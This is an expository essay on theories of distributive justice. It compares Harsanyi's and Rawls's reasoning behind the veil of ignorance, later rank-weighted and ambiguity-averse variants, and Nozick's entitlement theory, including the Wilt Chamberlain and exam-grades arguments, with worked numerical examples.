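Harsanyi and Rawls also disagreed about whether anyone can choose without probabilities. Harsanyi imagines a person choosing between two bets, one paying $100 if a certain candidate wins an election and the other paying $100 if he loses. Whichever bet she takes, she acts as if she thought that outcome at least as likely as the other. Harsanyi concludes that a party who follows maximin does not avoid probabilities either, because she acts as if she were nearly certain to be the worst-off person. He sees no justification for such an extreme guess, and adds that anyone who is not the worst off could complain if an ancestor had voted for institutions on that basis.

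The bets show that one can always describe a single choice by some probability, but not that a cautious person believes that probability. Someone who buys fire insurance at a high price may want to be safe without having any idea how likely a fire is. Rawls's later case for refusing society A also works when the odds are known, so Harsanyi's point about hidden probabilities leaves much of it unaffected.

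Daskal (2015), in *Original Position Models, Trade-offs and Continuity*, traces the dispute to continuity, one of the technical conditions in Harsanyi's third step. Suppose someone prefers a rich life with full liberty to a modest life with full liberty, and prefers either to life as a slave. Continuity requires that she accept some probability of slavery, perhaps a tiny one, in exchange for the chance of being rich instead of the certainty of a modest life. Harsanyi thinks we accept this kind of risk whenever we board a plane. He therefore rejects Rawls's strict priority for liberty and suggests that a poor country may sometimes be right to curtail some civil liberties if this is the only way to start economic growth.

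Continuity is hard to deny for a single person's gambles, since someone who refused every risk of death, whatever the benefit, could hardly leave the house. If a passenger takes a one-in-a-million risk and lands safely, nobody has suffered for his gain. But if a country of fifty million people has institutions that give each member a one-in-a-million chance of slavery, it has about fifty slaves, and the others' gains depend on their slavery. This does not refute continuity, but it gives people who accept it for their own lives a reason to hesitate before applying it to a society.

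Some economists thought the choice between Rawls's theory and utilitarianism made little practical difference. Kenneth Arrow argued in a 1973 article on Rawls's book that Rawls's position does not differ sharply from a utilitarianism that makes modest claims about what we can know of other people's well-being. Harsanyi agreed that the two theories usually give similar advice. He objected to treating maximin as a basic moral principle, but he was willing to use it as an approximation. For example, if a study based on maximin finds that the top income tax rate should be 50%, a utilitarian can infer that it should be no higher, and probably a little lower.

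Harsanyi also criticizes Rawls on how much each generation should save for later ones. If technical progress makes later generations richer anyway, the difference principle forbids saving for them, because saving would take from the poor to give to the rich. Rawls avoided this by assuming that the parties care about their descendants, which Harsanyi called an ad hoc exception. In a later edition, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Rawls assumed instead that earlier generations had followed the same principle that the parties choose for later ones. Utilitarianism can require too much saving, more than half of national income on some standard assumptions. Harsanyi thinks this figure is too high partly because investments so often become useless. For example, the United States and several European countries spent huge sums on canals just before the railways arrived.

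### Positions in between

A chooser can accept equal chances without maximizing expected utility. Buchak (2017), in *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance*, adopts Harsanyi's framework but argues that a rational person may also care about how a gamble's good and bad outcomes are spread. Buchak's chooser starts with the utility of the worst outcome and adds the gain from doing better, multiplied by a weight r(p), where p is the probability of that gain. If r(p) = p, the result is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², the chances of improvement count for less, and the chooser is cautious in a way that her utility scale does not capture.

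With square-root utility and r(p) = p², the chance of 0.8 of being among the better-off becomes a weight of 0.64. The scores are:

- Society A: 1 + 0.64 × (10 − 1) = 6.76
- Society B: 5.48 + 0.64 × (7.75 − 5.48) = 6.93
- Society C: 5, since everyone has the same

A won under Harsanyi's rule on the same scale. Now the poorest fifth of society has, in effect, 36% of the weight instead of 20%, and B beats A whenever that group's weight is above roughly a third.

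Buchak's view also differs from Rawls's, because everyone's gains still count. In society D from the previous section, one person in five has 28 and the rest have 90. On the same assumptions, D scores 7.98, well above B's score, so she would let the poorest fall from 30 to 28 for the sake of everybody else. She argues that we should choose cautiously behind the veil because, when we choose for other people without knowing how they feel about risk, we should not expose them to risks they could reasonably refuse.

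Nebel (2020) objects in *Rank-Weighted Utilitarianism and the Veil of Ignorance* that Buchak's method can go against what every rational individual prefers. Suppose that Ann and Bob both weigh risks by r(p) = p², so that a probability p of getting something better counts as p², and that the numbers are utilities. Under the first policy, Ann gets 3 and Bob gets 21. Under the second, Bob gets 20, and Ann gets 10 or 0 depending on a coin toss. Ann prefers the first policy because the toss is worth only 0.25 × 10 = 2.5 to her, and Bob prefers it because he gets 21 instead of 20. But a chooser with an equal chance of being either of them values the first policy at 3 + 0.25 × 18 = 7.5 and the second at 0.5625 × 10 + 0.25 × 10 = 8.125, and so picks the second.

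This happens because the weight of a loss depends on where it ranks among all the chooser's possible outcomes. Ann's bad luck has a probability of one half for her but only one quarter for the chooser. Nebel takes such results to undermine Buchak's argument. They show at least that a cautious chooser behind the veil does not always choose what equally cautious people would prefer if they knew who they were. Harsanyi's chooser never has this problem, since an average goes up whenever everyone's expected utility does.

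Rawlsians reject Buchak's starting point instead. Buchak claims that her view avoids Rawls's objection that utilitarians ignore the distinction between persons. In *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance*, Weithman (2025) argues that her defence of this claim depends partly on a version of Harsanyi's equal-chance assumption, which he considers untenable. If he is right, parties behind the veil cannot use her method, because they would have no probabilities to turn into weights.

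The philosopher Johan Gustafsson argued in 2018, in *The Difference Principle Would Not Be Chosen behind the Veil of Ignorance*, that the parties would reject the difference principle even if they had no idea of their chances of being anyone, because in some cases it is clearly against the interests of each of them. Suppose a coin toss will give either Ann or Bob 100 and the other 10, and the alternative is 11 for both. Judged by final shares, the difference principle favours the alternative, because the worst-off person gets 11 rather than 10. But a party knows that, whether she is Ann or Bob, the toss gives her an even chance of 100 and otherwise leaves her with 10, which is 1 less than the alternative. To know this, she needs the odds of the coin, which the veil does not hide, but not the odds of being Ann or Bob.

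A Rawlsian can reply that the difference principle concerns what people can expect over their lives, and that Ann and Bob have the same high expectations before the toss. On this reading the principle favours the toss, and the example fails. But this reading also allows a society to leave some people much poorer than others as long as everyone had the same chance beforehand, which is less protection than many readers think the principle offers.

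The philosopher Orri Stefánsson considers a chooser who dislikes unknown odds as such, a possibility that Harsanyi, Rawls and Buchak leave unexplored. Many people would rather bet on an urn with fifty red and fifty black balls than on one whose mixture of red and black they do not know, whichever colour they bet on. Economists call this ambiguity aversion. It differs from disliking risk, because someone can be comfortable betting on a fair coin but wary of the unknown urn. It also weakens Harsanyi's argument from the election bets, since no single probability of drawing red from the unknown urn explains this person's choices.

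In 1989 the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed a rule for such people: consider a range of probabilities and judge each option by the one least favourable to it. Suppose a chooser thinks her chance of being in the poorest group is between 10% and 40%. With square-root utility, she judges both societies at 40%, where A scores 6.4 and B scores 6.84, so she picks B. If she were sure the chance was 20%, she would follow Harsanyi and choose A. If she thought any chance from 0 to 100% was possible, she would follow maximin. The rule can therefore lead to Harsanyi's choice or Rawls's, depending on how much the chooser thinks she knows about the odds.

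Stefánsson argues that ambiguity aversion behind the veil leads to a form of egalitarianism. In an equal society, the chooser receives the same share whoever she turns out to be, so the unknown odds make no difference to her. She therefore has a reason to value equality itself, beyond any concern for the people at the bottom. She might still reject C because its equal shares are so small.

In all these proposals, the chooser compares positions without considering who occupies them. In *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle*, Otsuka (2025) argues that Rawls and his utilitarian opponents both overlook whether particular people are better or worse off than they could have been. Suppose Ann has 30 and Bob has 60 under one policy, and the amounts are swapped under another. A utilitarian and a Rawlsian both call the policies equally good, although Ann has a complaint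 about the first and Bob about the second. Otsuka defends the difference principle through reciprocity, measured from a starting point of equality, and holds that only this approach can justify the principle to each person. On this view, the best argument for Rawls's principle depends on who gains and who loses, which people behind the veil don't know.

### Hayek's lottery and the limits of ignorance

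The free-market economist Friedrich Hayek proposes a similar test in the second volume of *Law, Legislation and Liberty* (1976). He says that the best society is the one where we would choose to put our children if we knew that a lottery would decide their position. He writes that a person might admire the life of the old landed aristocracy but would think again on realizing that his children would far more probably be farm labourers. That person would then prefer an industrial society with fewer splendid positions and better prospects for most people. Hayek concludes that governments should protect a market order, since he thinks it does the most for the chances of a person picked at random, and he would add a guaranteed minimum income outside the market. His test is closer to Harsanyi's than to Rawls's, because he considers everyone's chances and not only the worst position. But his argument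 for markets also depends on a belief about how economies develop, and someone who expected markets to leave most people poor could use the same lottery to argue for socialism.

A chooser who does not know her place in society cannot pick a constitution to serve her own family, race or class, and she has some reason to consider every position. Rawls, Harsanyi and Hayek all draw these conclusions from ignorance of one's place. To go further, she needs to decide how bad the worst life may be, what to do without reliable odds, and whether to count all of people's desires. She also needs to predict what life will be like under each set of rules. Hiding her identity does not make that prediction easier, and if she gets it wrong, she may impartially choose a bad society.

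## Wilt Chamberlain and Nozick's entitlement theory

In society A, one person in five has a share of 1 and everyone else has 100. Once equal liberties are in place, Rawls, Harsanyi and Buchak can all use figures like these to compare A with its rivals. Nozick thinks we cannot tell from the figures whether A is just, because they leave out how people came by their shares. On his view, A is unjust if the rich robbed the poor, but A, B, C or D would be just if everyone in it had come by their share honestly. He bases this on his view of rights.

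### Rights that limit what anyone may do

Nozick opens his book by claiming that there are things no person or group may do to an individual without violating his rights. These rights are negative, meaning that they forbid others to kill, assault, rob or defraud him but do not oblige anyone to help him. A government therefore violates a man's rights if it forces him to support a stranger, but the man violates nobody's rights if he refuses to help, however desperate the stranger is.

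Someone could accept all these rights and still treat them in a utilitarian way, by trying to minimize the total number of violations. Suppose a mob, enraged by a crime, is killing people and burning houses. The authorities could end the riot by punishing a man they know to be innocent, which would violate his rights but protect the rights of dozens of others. Nozick thinks they must not do this. He treats rights as "side constraints", which limit what people may do in pursuit of any goal, including the goal of protecting rights. He avoids the question of whether a constraint gives way when respecting it would lead to a catastrophe.

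Nozick defends these constraints by appealing to the separateness of persons, which Rawls had also used against utilitarianism. Rawls writes of "an inviolability founded on justice", and Nozick likewise calls individuals inviolable. Eric Mack, a libertarian philosopher who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on Nozick, thinks Nozick runs together two claims. The first is that no gain to Bob can outweigh a loss to Ann. The second is that anyone who imposes the loss on Ann wrongs her. Someone could accept the first claim and still see nothing that forbids Bob to take what he wants. Mack thinks respect connects the two claims, because we respect other people's aims by not sacrificing those people to our own.

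In his 1975 review "Libertarianism Without Foundations", the philosopher Thomas Nagel objected that Nozick's rights were an "unargued premise". Nozick had admitted in the preface to *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* that he had no precise theory of their moral basis. In *ASU Turns Forty, and Thomas Nagel Recants…Sort Of*, on the blog Natural Rights Libertarian, Mark Friedman replies that every argument has to start somewhere and that Nozick does ground the rights in people's capacity for rational choice. Nagel later praised Nozick's account of rights as constraints in a foreword to a new edition, but denied that they include an unlimited right to acquire and dispose of property. Friedman finds this arbitrary because, in his view, whatever protects an adult's opinions must also protect her decisions about her money.

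Property does seem different from opinion in one way, because if I own a field, you may no longer walk across it, whereas my opinion doesn't stop you from holding another. So Nozick needs to explain how anyone comes to own a thing.

### How holdings become just

The entitlement theory has three parts:

- **Acquisition:** how a person may come to own something that nobody owns.
- **Transfer:** how someone entitled to a holding may pass it to another person, for instance by sale or gift.
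- **Rectification:** what to do when people have broken the rules of acquisition or transfer.

In Nozick's theory, a distribution is just if everyone is entitled to what they hold. Nozick argues that just steps from a just situation lead only to just situations, as valid steps from true premises lead only to true conclusions. The comparison with logic fails in one respect, because justice depends on what actually happened. A conclusion is true if someone could have derived it validly from true premises, even if nobody did, but a thief does not own his loot merely because his victims could have given it to him.

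Nozick does not say exactly which steps are just. The socialist philosopher G. A. Cohen illustrates the problem with a rolling pin that rolls downhill from one kitchen into another, where the neighbour mistakes it for one he lost. Nobody has done anything unjust, so on Cohen's reading of Nozick the neighbour now owns the pin. Mack answers that a step can be free of injustice without transferring ownership, because a transfer of ownership requires an informed and voluntary dealing between the two people. This answers Cohen's example, but the answer is Mack's rather than Nozick's, and Mack agrees that Nozick never explains why some ways of getting things confer ownership.

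The entitlement theory is a historical principle. For an end-state principle, only the shares matter, so it makes no difference if Ann and Bob swap places. Mack's encyclopedia entry has an example, to which names and totals are added here:

| | Ann | Bob | Cara | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution P | 12 | 10 | 9 | 31 |
| Distribution Q | 4 | 22 | 13 | 39 |
| Distribution R | 20 | 8 | 8 | 36 |

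Someone who wants the largest total picks Q, while someone who wants the most equal distribution, or who applies the difference principle, picks P. But suppose that Ann is Bob's slave in Q, with Cara as the overseer, that she still has to work for them one week a month in P, and that she is free in R. Then the case for R is obvious, but it depends on facts that aren't in the table.

Rawls can reply that equal liberty rules out slavery before anyone compares incomes, so the example does not refute his theory as a whole. A milder history is harder for him to answer. Suppose all three are free throughout, and Ann has 20 in R because she works in the evenings while the others rest. The difference principle still favours P. Rawls later suggested counting leisure as a primary good, which would help with this case, but not if Ann has 20 because of a friend's gift.

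Patterned principles make shares vary with some feature such as merit, need or effort. Nozick thinks that almost every theory of justice tries to complete the phrase "to each according to his", as though goods appeared from nowhere and then needed owners. In a free society some people earn wages, and others win bets, inherit houses or find things, so no single feature explains who has what. In his view, even Hayek, who opposed imposing any pattern, proposed one when he said that a free society rewards people for the benefits others see in their services. Nozick agrees that perceived benefit explains much of what people earn, but it doesn't explain gifts or inheritance, so he refuses to make it a standard.

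### Chamberlain's quarter of a million

Nozick asks readers to imagine that their society has adopted whatever distribution they consider just. Wilt Chamberlain, a star basketball player, then signs a contract that gives him 25 cents from each ticket to his team's home games. Spectators drop the money into a special box with his name on it. In one season a million people come, and he ends up with $250,000, more than anyone else has. If everyone began with $10,000, a spectator who came once now has $9,999.75, and Chamberlain has $260,000, about 26 times as much.

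Nozick thinks nobody can complain of injustice. His argument has these steps:

1. The starting distribution is just, since the reader chose it.
2. Each spectator is therefore entitled to his or her share of it.
3. Someone who is entitled to a share may give it away or exchange it.
4. The spectators freely exchanged part of their shares for a basketball game, and everyone else still has what they had before.
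5. Whatever arises from a just situation by just steps is itself just.
6. So the new distribution is just, although it no longer fits the reader's favourite pattern.

Nozick concludes that nobody can maintain a pattern without continually interfering in people's lives, by forbidding such exchanges or taking back what people received. Even under socialism, he says, he could melt down some of his possessions, build a machine, and give philosophy lectures to people who would crank the machine in return. The authorities would have to ban "capitalist acts between consenting adults". He allows that some very weak patterns might survive free exchange but thinks no pattern with an egalitarian element would.

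Showing only that patterns restrict liberty would not trouble people who think equality is worth some liberty, so Mack reads Nozick's argument as exposing a conflict within patterned theories. Their supporters declare certain shares just, then call the result unjust when people use them. In a fiftieth-anniversary essay on Nozick, Mack imagines planners who apply the difference principle and arrange incomes of $32,000, $34,000 and $70,000. The person in the middle unexpectedly builds a cabin in her evenings and sells it to the richest, which leaves the three with $32,000, $49,000 and $80,000. Nobody has lost anything, but a new tax could now raise the poorest to $35,000, so the difference principle makes the new distribution unjust. The planners impose the tax, people go on trading, and the problem returns.

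Rawls replied that his principle governs the standing rules of an economy, not each month's results. Chamberlain is entitled to what he earns under those rules, which include a tax rate he could have looked up before signing. If the rate is 70%, he keeps $75,000, and nobody has broken a promise to him. Nozick anticipated this reply in a footnote, where he allows that his argument might be acceptable within a system of background institutions that keep shares within limits, but says that anyone who wants such institutions must justify them. So they disagree mostly about step 3, and about whether a just share is one's own to use without limit or is subject to a known tax.

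Mack answers that economies keep changing, so a government that wants to do the most for the worst-off has to keep changing its rules, as Rawls admits. This is true, but people in a free market cannot know what their holdings will be worth either, as the philosopher Gordon Barnes argued against Mack. Rodgers and Rodgers (2017) try to answer Barnes in *Wilt Chamberlain Redux*. A tax rise does differ from a fall in prices, because somebody decides on it. But a libertarian who relies on this difference is objecting to the interference itself, and Mack's version was supposed to work without that objection.

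The philosopher Hillel Steiner noticed another limit, which Mack mentions in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy*. The argument works only against patterns that someone keeps reapplying. It doesn't count against dividing the land fairly once and then leaving people alone. But children born later would have no share unless somebody gave them one.

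### Cohen and Nagel on the spectators

In his best-known reply, *Robert Nozick and Wilt Chamberlain: How Patterns Preserve Liberty* (1977, online edition 2009), Cohen denies that the exchange leaves everyone else as they were. A great fortune gives its owner power over other people, and Cohen thinks this is a reason to limit what anyone may hold, however they came by it. The blog Philosophy, et cetera (2005) explains another of his points, that someone who will pay a quarter to see Chamberlain play may not want him to have the quarter, and that most people in an egalitarian society might think the game is not worth the resulting inequality.

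Nozick argued that people could not preserve a pattern voluntarily. They would all have to want it more than anything else, know which of their actions would upset it, and coordinate with strangers. But this difficulty may help Cohen. One fan's quarter hardly affects inequality, so a fan who dislikes inequality gains nothing by staying at home, and a tax that applies to everybody solves that problem. The tax also binds the fans who are happy to make Chamberlain rich, and Nozick would say that the majority has no right to bind them.

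Cohen also argued that private property restricts freedom. Chris Freiman, in *How Entrepreneurship and Private Enterprise Preserve Liberty*, illustrates this with a person who walks into Yankee Stadium without a ticket and is forced to leave. The state therefore uses force both when it protects Chamberlain's money and when it taxes him. A libertarian can answer that force counts against liberty only when it violates someone's rights. But then we have to know who has a right to the money before we can say which policy restricts liberty, so an appeal to liberty cannot settle who has that right.

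Nagel objects that principles of justice apply to whole societies over long periods, and that many contracts as harmless as Chamberlain's could add up to extreme inequality, which harms people who never signed any of them. Barnes develops this objection against Mack, who asked why anyone should expect the overall side effects to be bad. Barnes says this is a question of fact and that Mack offers no evidence. He seems right about that, though his own side needs evidence too. Rodgers and Rodgers answer that Nozick does not ignore cumulative harm, because the Lockean proviso, his limit on acquiring things, also applies to buying them. But the proviso protects people only against a severe kind of harm.

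A more popular objection is that Chamberlain owes society something for the public infrastructure he uses. Jankovic and Block (2026), in *What Does Wilt Chamberlain Owe to Society?*, reply that this claim raises difficult economic and philosophical puzzles. An obvious one is that the spectators used the same roads to get to the game. Nozick also denies that benefiting from a scheme is enough to oblige people to share its costs.

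Nozick also has an argument against redistribution that does not depend on the Chamberlain example. He says that taking the earnings from five hours of work is like making someone work five hours for another person's purposes. He asks why the state may tax a man who works evenings to earn money for films, when a man content to watch sunsets pays nothing and may not be made to give up his free evenings to help the needy. In his view, whoever decides what your work is for becomes "a part-owner of you".

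A taxpayer can choose his job and his hours, but Nozick answers that forced labour would still be forced if the labourer could choose between two tasks, or many. His comparison of taxation to forced labour depends on the wages belonging entirely to the worker before tax. Nagel, as the Mises Institute points out, denies that people have property rights independent of society, so he need not accept that the state is taking anything that already belonged to the worker.

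### What someone unsure of her place can count on

Suppose a woman knows that she will live in Nozick's society but not what position she will have there. She can count on her rights against force, theft and fraud. She may buy insurance, accept charity, or join a community whose members share their incomes. Nozick does not object if the rich give away everything they own, but nobody guarantees her a share. She cannot buy insurance against something that has already happened, such as being born poor or with a severe disability. Rawls's parties choose before they know such facts, so they can protect themselves against some of them.

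The Lockean proviso is the nearest thing to a guarantee. John Locke held that people come to own unowned things by mixing their labour with them, as long as they leave "enough, and as good" for others. Nozick doubts that mixing creates ownership. He asks whether pouring his can of tomato juice into the sea would make him the owner of the sea or just waste the juice.

Nozick keeps the condition about others, but only in a weak form. Read strictly, it would seem to forbid permanent ownership altogether. The last person to claim a plot of land leaves nobody else a plot to claim, so his claim is invalid. But then the person before him left him without a valid claim, so that claim is invalid too, and so on back to the first. Nozick's version allows people to lose the chance to claim a plot, as long as they are no worse off overall because they can no longer use the thing freely, and an owner may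 compensate them to meet this condition.

Under this rule, nobody may take the only water hole in a desert and charge whatever he likes. Nor may a man charge whatever he likes if he owned one water hole among many and all the others dry up, even though he has done nothing wrong. Nozick thinks it might be different if the man's water hole survived because of precautions he had taken. The owner of the only island in an area may not order a shipwrecked sailor off it. But a researcher who makes a life-saving drug from common chemicals may refuse to sell it except on his own terms. Sick people could have obtained the same chemicals, and without him there would be no drug, so he has not made them worse off.

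Nozick admits that the baseline for his proviso is hard to specify, and he leaves it open. Mack thinks it must be something like how well off a person would be if nobody had ever taken natural resources out of common use. That is a very low standard, and Nozick expects people in a free market to fall below it only in a catastrophe. If the poorest in society A have more than they could get by foraging in an unowned world, they have no claim on their neighbours who have 100. Crooked Timber's *Locke + Nozick = Locke* (2016) argues that the correct comparison is with the status quo, and that Nozick's case then collapses. This changes the subject somewhat, because the proviso concerns the effects of private ownership, not those of abolishing a welfare state. But the size of the guarantee does depend on the baseline.

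A more generous reading might give everyone an equal claim to the value of natural resources. Nozick cites the economist David Friedman's suggestion that rent on unimproved land and the price of untouched raw materials make up at most 5% of US national income. At that rate, an equal claim would be worth about a twentieth of the average income. Nozick notes that this estimate leaves out current wealth that came from such income in the past.

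In *The Examined Life* (1989) and *The Nature of Rationality* (1993), Nozick seemed to take back part of his libertarianism because of the symbolic value of actions, meaning what they express apart from what they achieve. On this view, official help for the poor can express common concern in a way that private charity cannot match. By 1997 he described his position in the 1989 book as "reservations about some of the views" in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*. In a 2001 interview he said that rumours of his deviation from libertarianism "were much exaggerated", and in his last book he still held that a society may force people only to respect one another's rights.

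### When nobody knows the history

If justice depends on history, many present holdings are suspect, because people acquired them through conquest, slavery or fraud, or from others who did. Nozick's principle of rectification is meant to correct this. It requires estimating what would have happened without the injustice, using probabilities where necessary, and then bringing about that distribution. This is easy if someone stole a goat yesterday, but if soldiers seized a valley two hundred years ago, nobody can say who would own it now. Without the seizure, many of the people now alive would never have been born.

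For such cases Nozick offers a rule of thumb. If victims of injustice generally end up worse off than they would otherwise have been, and if the worst-off group is the most likely to include victims of the gravest injustices or their descendants, then a rough way to correct past injustices might be to organize society so that the worst-off group does as well as possible.

Nozick's rule for rectifying past injustice is nearly the difference principle, but he bases it on ignorance of the past. The people applying it know their own place in society but not who wronged whom. They help the poorest because they probably owe them something, whereas Rawls's parties do so because any of them might be among the poorest. Nozick's rule would also be temporary, since nobody would need it once those injustices were rectified.

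Nozick adds that the example may be implausible. Suppose that in a population of a hundred, twelve of the twenty poorest people have a claim to compensation, as do sixteen of the other eighty. Taxing the eighty to benefit the twenty would pay twelve of the twenty-eight people with a claim. It would also pay eight people without a claim and tax sixteen people who have one.

Nozick concedes that without a full account of how to rectify past injustice, nobody can use his theory to condemn a particular scheme of transfer payments unless past injustice clearly could not justify it. He thinks introducing socialism "as the punishment for our sins" would go too far, but accepts that past injustices might require a more extensive state in the short run. Mack suggests that we should perhaps let old wrongs go when we lack the information to correct them. That would leave land and money with whoever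 has them now, including the heirs of thieves, and it is hard to see why someone who bases ownership on an honest history should accept it.

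## Exam grades and natural talents: what the veil leaves out

When nobody can find out how people acquired their property, Nozick is willing to consider a rule that favours the worst-off. Rawls's parties also choose such a rule, but they don't know how people acquired property because Rawls withholds this from them, even if people outside the original position know who built a house and who stole one. Nozick objects that withholding it settles in advance what sort of principle the parties will choose.

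### Manna from heaven

In the Bible, manna is food that falls from the sky, so nobody made it and nobody has a special claim to it. Nozick imagines a pie that appears in much the same way, on condition that everyone agrees how to divide it. If nobody can make threats, he expects people to choose equal slices. If equal slices made the pie smaller, they might well accept unequal ones to enlarge the smallest. So he grants that the difference principle is a plausible rule for sharing manna.

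Income is different, because people produce it. In society C everyone has 25, while in society B a fifth of the people have 30 and the rest have 60. For a population of a hundred, the total is 2,500 in C and 5,400 in B. If the eighty better-paid people in B produce more only when employers pay them more, we can tell that they are responsible for much of the extra 2,900. Nozick asks why this contribution gives them no special claim to what they add.

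*Does ‘manna from heaven’ matter for theories of justice* points out that G. A. Cohen also used manna against the difference principle. But Cohen thought the principle allowed too much inequality. He asked why talented people who sincerely believe in the principle should need extra pay to work harder. Nozick takes the same demand as a reason to think they may have a right to the extra pay.

### Four students and their grades

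Nozick's main example concerns students who have taken their exams but don't yet know the results. They must agree on how to share out the grades, which have to add up to the total the teacher awarded. A rule that Nozick calls the reverse-entitlement principle gives the highest grade to whoever earned the lowest, the second highest to whoever earned the second lowest, and so on.

| | Ann | Bob | Cara | Dan |
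|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grades as earned | 90 | 70 | 50 | 30 |
| Equal division | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Reverse entitlement | 30 | 50 | 70 | 90 |

If the students have to name a grade for each person, they will probably settle on 60 each. Nozick then supposes that someone posts a list headed "Entitlements" showing everyone's true grade. Cara and Dan still won't agree to it, because they would get higher grades under equal division and have no selfish reason to defer to the teacher.

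The students might instead choose a general principle, such as having an impartial examiner mark each paper on its merits, without knowing what this would mean for any of them. But a student who has no idea who she is has a one-in-four chance of each grade, whether the class adopts the earned grades or the reverse rule. The average is 60 and the worst grade is 30 under both. If the value of a grade is its square root, the average value is 7.60 under both and 7.75 under equal division. Harsanyi's rule, Buchak's rule and maximin therefore all rank the two principles equally. The student can't object that the reverse rule is unfair, because Rawls does not let the parties use ideas of fairness in their calculations.

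Nozick slightly overstates the point when he says that any probability calculation will produce this tie. A student who gave herself chances of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of being Ann, Bob, Cara and Dan would expect 70 from the earned grades and only 50 from the reverse rule. The tie holds only if she has no reason to think she is one of the better students. Nozick sees that she might be tempted to think so because she is reasoning so well about principles, but he warns that the others may be silently working through dazzling arguments of their own.

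Nozick concludes that the parties compare principles only by the distributions they lead to. Any principle they agree on must therefore be fundamentally an end-state principle, even if they express it as a rule about procedures.

In one respect, grades make the argument look stronger than it is, because a grade is supposed to reflect how well somebody did. A transcript that gives Dan 90 is therefore false, whereas an income isn't a record of performance. Nozick admits that grading is an imperfect example because it serves social purposes. But he could replace the grades with houses that four people have built for themselves. The reverse rule would give the best house to the person who built the worst, and the parties would still have no reason to prefer either that rule or letting people keep their own houses.

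### Choosing before the work is done

Nozick's students choose how to divide the grades after they have finished studying, whereas Rawls's parties choose rules for people who have yet to do their work. The parties know enough psychology and economics to predict how people will respond to those rules.

Suppose the students choose a grading rule before the course begins. Under equal division, a student who raises her mark by 4 gains only 1, because the improvement is split among four students. Under the reverse rule, she would do best by coming last. If everyone can foresee this, the reverse rule no longer ties with earned grades. Perhaps equal division would lead to so little work that everyone ended up with 40, while earned grades with extra teaching for the weakest would lead to 85, 65, 50 and 45. Even a student who follows maximin would then choose earned grades.

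Nozick allows that one might derive historical rules from end-state principles, and he cites Hayek's argument that a free capitalist society does more for its worst-off members over time than any alternative. If Hayek was right, the parties behind the veil could choose free markets for the sake of the poorest. Pazner, in *Entitlement Principles and the Original Position*, treats the original position as separable from the difference principle, so someone who rejects the principle can still begin from behind the veil.

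But Nozick thinks such derivations give the wrong reasons and will sometimes give the wrong results. Suppose the teacher could move 5 marks from Ann to Dan without discouraging anyone, leaving the class with 80, 65, 50 and 50. Students following maximin would approve, since the lowest grade rises from 45 to 50. Someone who believes Ann is entitled to her 85 will say the teacher has taken something from her. People behind the veil protect earnings only as far as doing so is useful, and a Rawlsian can readily accept this description of economic rewards.

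### Who is begging the question?

Nozick does not think his criticism requires a complete theory of entitlement. He argues that if any historical principle is basic to justice, a procedure that cannot arrive at it must be wrong. This is correct, but it gives no reason to believe that any historical principle is basic, and someone who thinks all entitlements depend on social rules can accept the whole argument and remain a Rawlsian.

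Nozick also argues from the veil's purpose, which is to stop people from tailoring principles to their own advantage. The principle "Let people keep what they have justly acquired" names nobody and applies to everyone, so it isn't tailored in any obvious way, yet the veil makes it impossible for anyone to choose it for its own sake. In a footnote, Nozick considers the reply that the principle is tailored because it suits people with property and talents. He answers that calling it tailored means calling it unfair, and its fairness is what is in dispute. He admits that it is hard to say which side is begging the question.

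In 1971 Rawls did not offer the parties libertarianism as an option. He discussed a similar view, which he called the system of natural liberty, in an earlier and more informal part of the book. In *Rawls on libertarianism*, a set of course notes from Pomona College, Michael Green reads that part as Rawls's reasons for leaving libertarianism off the list. Rawls's later offer to add it answers the complaint that he had excluded a competitor, but not Nozick's objection. Nozick had already written that entitlement could go on the list but that there would be no point. The parties would judge it by the worst position it might leave them in, and a historical principle guarantees nothing about that position.

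Rawls answered the Chamberlain example by saying that the difference principle governs only the standing rules of an economy. In *Political Liberalism* (1993) he built on this answer by denying that such a principle imposes a pattern, since it does not require incomes at any moment to be equal or to stay within a certain range.

This reply doesn't refute Nozick's point about the type of principle. He had written in 1974 that a principle doesn't become historical merely by regulating a process, since utilitarians could then say the same of theirs. Suppose that legislators find that the poorest would have 28 under a tax rate of 30% and 30 under a rate of 50%. Under the difference principle, they should choose the higher rate because the poorest end up with more. Once the rate is set, each person's income depends on what she does and what others freely pay her. The difference principle is therefore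 an end-state principle for choosing rules that are themselves historical.

This mixture may be why a reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews says they only hazily feel the force of Rawls's distinction between setting fair rules beforehand and redistributing afterwards.

Nozick also shows that the difference principle depends on the overall distribution in a way that many patterned principles do not. Suppose that three groups have 10, 20 and 60, and that the government cannot give more to the poorest but could tax the richest to help the middle group. On the simplest version of the difference principle, this distribution is just. If the poorest group then emigrated with its belongings, the middle group would be the worst-off, and the remaining incomes would become unjust although none of them had changed. A Rawlsian can answer that what people owe one another depends on who is cooperating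 with whom, but this confirms that the principle applies to the whole distribution and not to each person's claim.

In his most extreme example, Nozick asks why a society that wants to help its worst-off members should not take an eye from a sighted person and give it to a blind one. He grants that this sounds "slightly hysterical". Rawls's basic liberties include the physical integrity of the person and rank above the difference principle, so the parties would forbid the transfer. But they would do so because each of them would rather not risk losing an eye, whereas most of us think that our eyes are ours before anyone agrees to anything. If that is true of eyes, Nozick can ask what else is ours in the same way.

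### Why the veil hides talents

Christman (2015), in *Our talents, our histories, ourselves*, asks whether those who draft principles for basic institutions should consider people's talent, sex or race. Few philosophers now want principles that favour one sex or race. Talent is a harder case, because a hospital has good reason to ask how skilled a surgeon is.

Rawls reaches his view by criticizing the system of natural liberty, which has a free market, equal legal rights and careers open to anyone with the ability. In that system, people's shares depend heavily on their family's wealth and on the abilities they were born with. He calls these influences "arbitrary from a moral point of view". A society could correct for family alone by giving children good schools, but Rawls thinks this is not enough. If it is unfair for a child to do badly because her parents were poor, it seems just as unfair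 if the reason is that she was born with less ability.

Green uses this argument against Rawls's own ranking of principles. If social and natural disadvantages are equally arbitrary, it is hard to see why a society should spend money on giving equally talented children equal chances rather than directly on the worst-off. Rawls can answer that people value a fair chance at worthwhile positions for more than the income they bring, but that reason has nothing to do with arbitrariness.

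*A Rawlsian Case for Libertarianism* gives the example of Jane, who earns more because she invented a computer program that cuts her firm's costs. On Rawls's view, a society's laws may let her keep the extra income, but her talents give her no basic right to it.

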